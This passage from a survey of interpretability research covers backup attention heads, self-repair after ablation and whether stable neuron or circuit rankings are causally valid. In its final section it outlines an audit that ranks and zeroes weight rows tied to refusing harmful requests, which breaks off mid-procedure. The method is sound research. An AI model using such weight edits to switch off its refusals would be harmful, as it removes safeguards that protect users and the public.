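*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* proposes measuring stability without fixed groups. Its method checks whether the features selected from different samples span similar spaces, so a close substitute counts almost as much as the original. This suits a researcher who wants to know what information a layer carries, but not an engineer who needs to choose which neuron to edit. The method would also treat D as a perfect substitute for C, because it compares the neurons' activations and not their effects on the output.

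## Backup units that appear only after another unit is removed

Researchers have to find the members of a redundant group before they can score it. Ablation and gradient methods usually score each unit while the rest of the network works normally. If a unit contributes only after another unit is removed, these methods can give it a score of zero, ranking it alongside units that do nothing. The methods then disagree about which units belong on the list, as well as how to share the credit.

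### Overdetermination and preemption

Ablation relies on a counterfactual definition of a cause, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller argues that this definition systematically misses redundant causes, and gives an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough to break the bottle, the break is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken the bottle a moment later. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw was not a cause under the counterfactual definition.

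Cases where a backup takes over are rare in everyday life, but neural networks contain a lot of redundancy. Collecting more data of the same kind will not help, because the ablation test will miss the same units every time. Mueller adds that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The results would then be biased towards whatever the network stores only once.

Mueller considers preemption easier to deal with than overdetermination, because researchers can remove the units they have already found and see which new ones start to matter. But they have to find a first unit before they can do this, and if the backup compensates perfectly, removing that unit has no effect. In practice, researchers can find the first unit because the compensation is incomplete, or because they measure what the unit itself adds to the output.

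When Mueller wrote in 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. When several units promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Shilov and colleagues later studied six neurons after the word "an" that come close to overdetermination, since removing any one of them has little effect. However, the neurons are in six different layers, so the later ones might be responding to the loss of an earlier one.

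### Active duplicates and dormant backups

Two small networks show the difference. Each has a primary neuron P and a second neuron K, and each outputs 1 on the input being explained.

In the first network, K is an active duplicate of P. Both are 1 and the output is min(1, P + K), as with A and B in the four-unit network. In the second, K is a dormant backup with activation 1 − P, and the output is P + K. K is 0 while P is 1, but if P is set to 0, K rises to 1 and the output does not change. The last column of the table adds an idle neuron, whose activation is always 1 and which does not affect the output.

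| Test | Active duplicate | Dormant backup | Idle neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when this neuron alone is removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in output when its normal activation is restored and all others are held at zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in its activation when P is removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output when it is removed after P | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating one unit at a time cannot distinguish an active duplicate, a dormant backup and an idle neuron. Restoring units finds the duplicate but misses the backup, whose normal activation is zero. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations into inactive units, which would work here because setting K to 1 while P is active raises the second network's output to 2. Removing P is more informative, because the third row distinguishes a duplicate from a backup and the fourth distinguishes both from an idle neuron.

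### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the first well-known example of backup units, found while studying how GPT-2 small chooses the right name in the IOI task. The researchers traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they ablated all three, other heads took over the copying. They called these heads backup name movers, and warned that the structure researchers find in the model will depend on what they have already ablated.

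Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured this handover. They set the three name movers to zero and recorded each head's direct contribution to the margin (the right name's score minus the wrong name's). A direct contribution excludes the head's effects through later units.

| | Intact network | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
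| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers contribute almost as much as the whole margin, yet removing them lowers it by only 0.28, so anyone relying on ablation would conclude that they hardly matter. The backup heads already contribute 0.57 in the intact network, which shows that real backups can fall between the two kinds of neuron in the example above.

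The eight backups account for only about half of the compensation. Their contribution rises by 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.17. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains much of the rest. Two heads normally work against the name movers. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, these heads attend to that word and lower its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, one of them suppresses a second "love". When the name movers are removed, the prediction is weaker, so the two heads stop lowering the right name's score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads.

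Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name the name movers have already copied and more to it once the name movers are removed. Both kinds of response raise the margin after an ablation, but only the backup heads take over the lost function.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they resample-ablated one layer at a time and measured how the direct contributions of all later layers changed. In some cases, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute much more, which they called the Hydra effect.

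At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score lost by the model's preferred next token. The lost contribution predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's score and now lowered it less. The strongest statistical evidence for self-repair therefore mostly reflects weaker suppression by these MLP layers rather than other units taking over.

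A small ablation effect can be accurate or misleading, depending on its cause. Suppose a unit adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Researchers count the other 0.7 as self-repair, but nothing has replaced the first unit. Its net effect was always 0.3, and ablation measures that correctly. When a backup unit takes over, the ablation effect is misleading because it is small even though the removed unit's contribution did reach the output before the removal.

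### How common and how complete self-repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on narrow tasks. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with a million tokens of text for many of them. Their measure is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's score after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For example, if a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

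Many heads in later layers showed self-repair when averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still did some damage. For the same head, it ranged from very little on some tokens to overcompensation on others, where the correct token scored higher without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablation.

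Rushing and Nanda reach a fairly reassuring conclusion for circuit research, because a few units matter far more than the rest and will often stay near the top of the list even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Units close to the cut-off are at greater risk, because the amount of self-repair differs between units and can change their order. The argument also applies only to primary units whose effects are partly hidden by self-repair, not to backups whose effects in the intact network are close to zero.

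### What produces self-repair

Some self-repair requires no unit to change its behaviour, because it comes from the normalisation of the final activations. Removing a head usually makes their overall size smaller, so dividing by that size amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, and no later unit responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

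Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale makes the drop more than a third smaller.

For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The choice of reference value therefore affects how much self-repair occurs as well as the initial damage.

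Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they describe as a rough indication. To get it, they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because the raw percentages were too extreme to average. They also sometimes describe the figure as 30% of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

A second mechanism works through neurons that normally oppose a head's output, as in the example with 1 and 0.7. A few neurons can provide much of the self-repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons changed from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair,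 so a fixed list of backup neurons for that head would often be wrong.

The reason networks develop backup units is less clear. According to McGrath and colleagues, the researchers who discovered backup heads suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so favors networks that can work without them. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed the effect, so dropout is not necessary. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would also favor spare capacity.

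Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers simply refine the current guess at the next token. On this account, several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it signals that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text, so "backup" describes their role in the IOI task, not a permanent specialisation. However, they also observed informally that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

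Recent work on damaged inputs fits the idea that networks can compensate without being trained to. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences, using only clean examples. The larger, ten-layer model still continued half of the test sequences correctly when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Removing some or all of the eight heads in a single layer left this ability close to normal, averaged over the layers. This is indirect evidence about backup units, because the average could hide a single vital layer and because Garg and Beck describe recovery from damaged inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

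### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues propose a method for finding backups, called conditional co-ablation or CoAx. The researcher supplies a set S of primary units, and the method scores every other unit u by how much more its removal matters once S has gone:

1. Remove u from the intact network and measure the change in output.
2. Remove S, and use the resulting output as a new starting point.
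3. Remove u as well, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

In symbols, if z(M) is the list of scores for all possible next tokens after removing the set M, and ∅ is the empty set, then

CoAx(u) = ℰ[ z(S) − z(S ∪ {u}) ] − ℰ[ z(∅) − z({u}) ].

ℰ measures the size of a change v in the token scores by its variance across tokens, Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over prompts. Here pᵢ is the intact network's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average of v under those probabilities. A change that raises every score equally has size zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

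The subtraction gives a score of zero to any unit u that matters equally before and after the removal of S. The method does not separate active duplicates from dormant backups, since both have no effect before the removal and some effect after it. ℰ also ignores direction, so a unit can score highly because it works against the right answer more strongly after the removal.

### Why the intact network may not be enough

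Gong and colleagues prove that some backups look exactly like irrelevant units in the intact network. Their example has a primary path q, a backup b and an irrelevant unit n, all equal to 1. The output is

F = q + (1 − q)b.

While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. The backup unit b and the irrelevant unit n therefore have the same activation (1), the same gradient (0) and the same effect when ablated (0). Any score that depends only on these three quantities ranks them equally. Once q is set to 0, the output equals b, so removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect. CoAx gives b a positive score and n a score of zero.

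The proof isn't specific to dormant backups. When q and b are 0 or 1, F equals min(1, q + b), so b could equally be described as an active duplicate of q. The proof also applies only to scores that use those three quantities. Integrated gradients (IG) can avoid the problem if its path raises all the units from zero together. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − q, which averages 1/2 over that path, so b scores 0.5 and n scores 0.

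### Interaction terms

A second proof shows what CoAx adds to single ablation. For two units, the interaction is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. For A and B in the four-unit network it is 1, since only removing both lowers the output. For larger sets, the interaction is the joint effect minus the effects and interactions of all the smaller sets inside it.

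The effect of removing any set is therefore the sum of the single effects and interactions inside it. To find the effect of removing u after S, subtract the total for S from the total for S and u together. Every term without u appears in both totals and cancels. The terms that remain are u's own effect and its interactions with members of S:

(effect of u after S) − (effect of u alone) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}),

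where I is the interaction and the sum runs over every non-empty subset R of S.

For example, suppose any one of three units X, Y and Z is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing one or two of them does nothing, so each unit's individual effect and every pairwise interaction are zero. Removing all three lowers the output by 1, so the three-way interaction is 1. Testing every pair would miss this effect, but removing Z after X and Y would reveal all of it.

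With three primary units, each candidate has seven such interactions. CoAx measures their sum without calculating each one, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. On the IOI task, it needed 283 runs to score 141 heads, not counting the run of the intact network. A version that measured only interactions between pairs needed 567 runs and did almost as well, so interactions among three or more units seem to matter little in this circuit.

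### Finding the backup heads

Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, moving one layer at a time | 0.581 |
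| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.650 |
| Best intact-network attribution score, a corrected gradient method | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the name movers in the intact network | 0.93 |
| Growth in the corrected gradient score after removing the name movers | 0.938 |
| Growth in ablation effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

Most of the performance comes from comparing the two states, since gradients perform nearly as well as ablation when used in the same way. Which heads are removed also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the backups do not simply respond to any disturbance of that size.

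Normalisation does not explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model, the AUC rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads became negative.

CoAx's ranking is less precise for someone who needs a short list than its AUC of 0.941 suggests. Only four of the eight known backups were in its top eight, and about six were in its top 20. Dividing the later effect by the earlier one, instead of subtracting, put all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues keep subtraction as the default partly because it has the exact interpretation in terms of interactions.

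Some of CoAx's apparent mistakes may be real backups that nobody has labelled. Removing all three name movers and all eight backups lowers the margin by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). But about half of the original margin remains, and the model still scores the right name higher on 71% of prompts, so other units must be supporting the behaviour.

### Correlation as a clue

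Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers from prompt to prompt, without removing anything. The 0.93 for this correlation is the result hardest to reconcile with a general claim that the intact network hides its backups, because the backups were already active together with the heads they replace.

This is consistent with the proof, which covers only information about one unit at a time. Part of the success comes from depth, because the name movers and their backups are all in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, correlation reached 0.776 and CoAx 0.909. The result still suggests a low-compute way to choose candidates, which researchers can then test by removing them after the primary units.

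A head's behavior can be as informative as its effect. Gong and colleagues built a second reference set without ablating any name movers. They looked for heads that attended to the right name, could copy names and contributed little to the margin, and found five, including three of the known backups. CoAx recovered these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, while single ablation scored 0.444, which is worse than chance.

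To test whether the selected heads produce the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held each method's top eight heads at their intact outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90 with CoAx's selection held fixed and by 0.57 with the eight known backups. It fell more for the best intact-network attribution score (1.36), even though its top eight included none of the known backups, and for correlation (1.97). The gradient score ignores sign, so its selection may include heads that normally suppress the right name. Holding those heads fixed would also block repair, because their suppression could not weaken. An intact-network score can therefore find heads that matter after an ablation while missing the backups that replace the removed heads.

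### Beyond the IOI task

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, CoAx scores had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head contributed to the repair. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and then the ten other heads that each method ranked highest. Removing CoAx's choices did more damage than removing random heads in every model, averaging 6.7 times as much, but the best gradient score calculated on the intact network averaged 6.9 times. Induction heads may have fewer dormant backups for intact-network scores to miss. CoAx's large advantage in finding backups has so far appeared only in GPT-2 small on one task, the only setting where researchers have labelled the backup heads.

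CoAx also requires the researcher to supply the primary set. An incomplete set seems to be acceptable, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Single ablation is a poor way to choose the set because self-repair hides the primary units too. The name movers were easy to find because Wang and colleagues measured their direct effects on the output. A primary unit that acts mainly through later units would be harder to find this way.

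### Which methods miss backups

This objection applies most strongly to single ablation, which by definition gives a perfect backup unit a score of zero. But CoAx is also a form of ablation, so the objection is to removing units one at a time, not to interventions in general.

Gradients at the actual activations have the same weakness, because they measure small changes to a network in which the primary units still work. IG does better only if its path weakens those units. Gong and colleagues' version moved one attention layer at a time, so the name movers in layers 9 and 10 were still fully working when it scored a backup in layer 11. If the path runs from zero to the actual activations, IG also gives no credit to a completely silent backup, because the backup's activation stays at zero.

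Shapley values cover every combination of present and absent units, including those in which a backup matters, but whether they credit the backup depends on how present units are treated. In the second small network, P and K each score 0.5 if present units respond to the absence of others. If present units instead keep their activations from the intact network, K stays at 0 even when P is absent, so P scores 1 and K scores 0.

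Averaging over orders dilutes a backup unit's credit even when the units still present respond to a removal. Suppose a backup matters only when three primary units are all absent. It then gets credit in a quarter of all orders, those in which it is removed after all three. Ghorbani and Zou's image classifier fails once a random tenth of its filters are gone. In a network that fragile, the backup gets credit only if all four units are in the first tenth removed, with the backup last. This happens in one order in 40,000, whereas a unit that works alone gets credit in one order in ten.

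COAR has a similar problem. If each run removes 5% of the units, about one run in 8,000 removes three particular units together, and about one in 160,000 also removes the backup. Even COAR's maximum of 200,000 runs would remove all four units together only about once.

GPT-2's backups are easier to detect than this because they respond gradually. The average effect of removing one of them grows from 0.046 in the intact network to 0.059 after one name mover is removed and 0.102 after all three are. Shapley values could reflect some of that growth, through the orders in which only one name mover is missing. Gong and colleagues did not include Shapley values in their comparison, so it is not known how many of the eight backups this method would recover.

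## How much rankings vary, and whether a stable ranking is a correct one

Gong and colleagues could check their rankings against eight backup heads that other researchers had already identified. Most studies have no such list, so researchers often rely on reproducibility. A ranking seems more trustworthy if two methods pick the same units, or if one method picks the same units from different data. But reproducibility is a good guide only if stable rankings also tend to be causally valid, meaning that intervening on the top units changes the behaviour as their scores predict.

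Caraker and colleagues measured how often rankings flip between retrained models. The studies below instead keep each trained network fixed and change the method, the data or the settings.

### Agreement between methods

In 2023, Fan and colleagues compared six ways of ranking neurons by how well they encode a linguistic property, such as a part of speech. Two use simple statistics. One of these, Probeless, takes a neuron's average activation on words that have the property and subtracts its average on all other words. The other four train a classifier to predict the property from the activations, then rank the neurons by their importance to the classifier.

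Researchers had usually tested such a ranking by training another classifier on its top neurons. This was a weak test because even random neurons did well. In BERT, a classifier trained on 100 random neurons identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% for the top 100 neurons from four of the methods. The test also favoured rankings that were themselves derived from classifiers.

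Fan and colleagues therefore scored each method by how much its top neurons overlapped with those of the other methods. They report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but the average overlap was much lower. These are the average Jaccard overlaps for parts of speech in three layers of BERT:

| Ranking method | Average overlap with the others |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
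| Classifier with a mixed penalty (elastic net) | 0.258 |
| Classifier that favours few neurons (lasso) | 0.240 |
| Classifier that spreads its weights (ridge) | 0.177 |
| Overlap between high activations and the concept | 0.156 |
| Gaussian classifier | 0.086 |
| Random choice | 0.021 |

Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard overlap of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their members, so even the best average overlap, 0.269, corresponds to sharing about 42% of the neurons in each list. The last layer, whose neurons were strongly correlated, was the hardest to interpret.

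They assume that neurons found by several methods are more informative. This is plausible, but three of the six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalties, so some of the agreement may come from shared errors. When neurons are interchangeable, the methods can also pick different ones, which lowers the agreement on each. The rankings measure what neurons encode, not how they affect the output, so a neuron like D in the four-unit network could rank highly under all six methods and still have no effect.

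Agreement can also be low for rankings based on causal effects. The two gradient-based methods that Li and Subramani compared, EAP-IG and RelP, chose circuits of MLP neurons for the same task with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the Spearman correlation between the two methods' scores on the same prompt averaged 0.36. These figures don't establish whether one method is wrong or both have found units that can do the same job.

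A test with a known answer can help check whether a ranking is correct. In 2024, Chang and colleagues tested localisation methods this way by planting known neurons. Such a test can expose a method that misses the right neurons, but a method that does well on planted neurons may do worse on mechanisms that a network learns by itself, which may be more redundant.

### Variation between data samples

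In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They extracted circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B with EAP-IG, which here scores the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a second year so that it is later than the first.

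The main test used 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, made by drawing examples at random with replacement. Each sample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37%. Other tests used new datasets of the same kind and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts. The circuit error in the table is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard overlap | Mean circuit error |
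|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8. The average of 0.561 is far below that.

To find the source of the variation, they calculated exact patching effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs. A connection's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean, so its importance really differs between inputs. With attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging such noisy scores over a limited sample and applying a cut-off can produce different circuits even when no two connections are redundant.

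Some circuits had similar error rates despite sharing few connections, which looks like evidence of redundancy. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG selected 28 connections and another selected 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet their error rates were 19% and 20%. But similar error rates don't establish that circuits are interchangeable, because the circuits may just be about equally bad. On IOI, circuits with 3, 7 and 12 connections all had an error rate of 69%.

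Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with the existence of several valid circuits, but could also come from small samples or approximation errors. They measured instability but did not test whether redundancy causes it.

### Better scores and separate templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduced part of this variation by changing the score. EAP-IG uses the IG-inputs shortcut, which multiplies an average gradient by an activation's total change. The paper's method, CEAP, uses conductance instead.

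EAP-IG and conductance can rank connections differently even without redundancy. Suppose two connections contribute separately to an output as the input moves from α = 0 to α = 1. The first has an activation of α² and contributes the square of that activation, which reaches 1. The second has an activation of 0.8α and contributes that activation unchanged, which reaches 0.8. Patching and conductance both give them scores of 1 and 0.8. EAP-IG gives them 2/3 and 0.8, which reverses their order. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions like these, conductance always preserves the order that patching gives, while EAP-IG may not.

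They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the circuits from each sample. Across four models and three tasks, the overlap between circuits was generally higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about the same. The CEAP circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well as the EAP-IG circuits did. This suggests that estimation error caused some of the instability, because a more accurate score for the same network reduced it.

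The wording of the prompts was a second source of variation. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several templates, and the circuits formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit averaged over a mixture of templates can therefore shift when the mixture changes.

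By contrast, Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing. One reason may be that they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts. They also did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. However, Wu and colleagues report that circuits depended on the template in all three tasks.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models use "redundant algorithms", by which they mean separate procedures for prompts that a person would solve in the same way. They do not mean that one procedure can replace another on the same prompt. In one case they describe, a circuit taken from one prompt to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another. To test for redundancy in the sense used here, a researcher would need to remove one template's circuit and check whether the other template's circuit could still produce the answer.

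### Different circuits, similar performance

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was copying, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. In four conditions, they drew the words in each prompt from a single frequency band, from rare to common, and in a fifth they mixed words from all four bands. They took three samples per condition and ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

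Circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was lower by 0.013 to 0.032, a small but statistically reliable difference. Someone who compared only the connections might therefore conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

The functional tests do not support that conclusion. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on new data from the same band, average accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original level in every model.

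They also identified a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, adding the rest of a band's circuit to this core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. They call the added connections specific to one band, but the gain equals the entire difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuits, so the added set probably includes connections that some of the other bands share.

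Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of this gap in every model except the smallest. Much of the variation therefore involves connections that a circuit does not need.

A positive control makes these results more convincing by showing that the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and giving a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the trained models. In those six, the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

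However, the copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger.

This study comes closer to testing redundancy than the previous two, but does not isolate it. Removing any one of the 75 circuits lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%. The circuits must therefore depend on something they share, because if they were independent backups, removing one would have left another working. The connections that differ between circuits might substitute for one another, or many might be unnecessary. A direct test would take two circuits and remove the connections found in only one of them, first each circuit's set separately and then both sets together.

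### An audit of neuron selectors

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared stability and causal validity directly in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They ranked the rows of the weight matrices in a language model's attention and MLP layers. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows. Each row produces one number, so setting the row to zero makes that number zero on every input. This is a form of zero ablation and requires no retraining.

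They tested each ranking from both ends:

- **Least relevant first** removes the rows with the lowest scores. If the ranking is right, the model should keep working.
- **Most relevant first** removes the rows with the highest scores. If the ranking is right, the model should break quickly.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

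The audit covered five base models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters: three from the LLaMA-3 family, one Qwen3 model and one Gemma-3 model. It compared seven ways of selecting rows, including random selection. Mean activation ranks rows by the average size of their output, and weight size ranks them by their weights alone. Wanda combines the weights with the typical size of a row's inputs. IG and LRP trace each row's contribution to the model's prediction, and the seventh method averages the IG and LRP rankings.

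To measure stability, Eswar and colleagues compared each ranking calculated from 8 text samples with the one calculated from 128. The smaller set was part of the larger one, which makes every ranking look somewhat more stable than it would with separate samples. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose perplexity before any removal was 10.6, were:

| Selector | Spearman correlation, 8 vs 128 samples | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
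|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| IG and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Weight size | uses no data | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Mean activation gives almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, but removing the rows it ranks lowest raises LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity to 139,874. That is worse than guessing uniformly from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Integrated gradients gives a less stable ranking, but removing the same number of its lowest-ranked rows leaves a perplexity of 97.8.

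A stable ranking shows only that what the method measures changes little from sample to sample. The clearest example is ranking by weight size, which uses no data and so gives the same ranking for every sample. Yet removing the 30% of rows it ranks lowest gives a perplexity of over a million.

Li and Subramani also found that circuits that were consistent across prompts were not always important to the task. On a Boolean logic task, the same attention heads and MLP blocks recurred across prompts, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones. Circuits of MLP neurons were much less consistent, yet removing them generally did more damage, relative to random removal, than removing circuits of heads and blocks.

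Stability is still useful for checking whether a sample is large enough. As Eswar and colleagues increased the number of samples from 8 to 128, IG's ranking became more stable, and the model's perplexity after removing the 30% of units IG ranked lowest fell from 123 to 98. But a larger sample cannot correct a poor scoring method. With mean activation, perplexity fell from about 191,000 to 140,000, which still left the model useless, and with Wanda it rose from about 197,000 to 360,000.

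### How far the audit supports the rankings

The audit favours IG and LRP, but neither reliably identifies rows that the model doesn't need. Removing the 30% of rows that IG ranks lowest in LLaMA-3.1-8B reduced average accuracy on eight language tests from 67% to 38%. Removing the rows that LRP ranks lowest reduced it to 29%, which is worse than the 32% left after removing rows at random, even though LRP did better than random removal on perplexity.

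Mean activation also fails mainly at the bottom of its ranking, because it gives low scores to many rows that the model depends on. Its top rows are important, since removing the top 5% raised perplexity to about 715,000, compared with 653,000 for IG and 611,000 for LRP. Removing random rows gave averages of 101 and 5,647 in two sets of runs.

For this reason, the first perplexity column is more informative than the second. Removing the top 30% breaks the model under every method, and differences between broken models mean little. Eswar and colleagues score each ranking by subtracting the first column from the second, arguing that this cancels any general harm from zeroing rows. By that score, IG beats mean activation by less than a factor of two, but their perplexities after removing the lowest-ranked rows differ by a factor of about 1,400.

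The results also depend on the model and on how many rows are removed. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the 10% ranked lowest by IG raised it to 57.1. The rows with the lowest mean activation were presumably inactive on the test text. When Eswar and colleagues removed 20% of rows, selecting them by mean activation broke the model, while selecting them by IG gave a perplexity of 70.8.

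The audit gives some evidence that rankings are more likely to be correct where methods agree. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing only the rows that both IG and LRP ranked in their lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 10.7, almost the same as the original 10.6. This set is smaller than either list, since their Jaccard overlap of about 0.5 implies that they share about 20% of all rows. But removing the lowest 20% by IG's ranking alone gave a perplexity of 39.0.

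### Installing refusal with different rows

In the second part of the audit, Eswar and colleagues tested whether the rankings could identify rows linked to refusing harmful requests. They used three instruction-tuned LLaMA models and an instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. The requests covered hate, crime, adult content, and medical and legal topics, and each harmful prompt had a similar but harmless counterpart.

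They built each set of rows as follows:

1. Take the scores of tokens that begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately", and subtract the scores of tokens that begin compliant answers, such as "Sure".
2. Use IG or LRP to find how strongly each row pushes this difference towards compliance.
3. Subtract the row's ranking on harmless prompts from its ranking on harmful ones, so that rows involved in answering any request cancel out.
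4. Lower the scores of rows that matter for predicting ordinary text.
5. Set the highest-scoring rows to zero.

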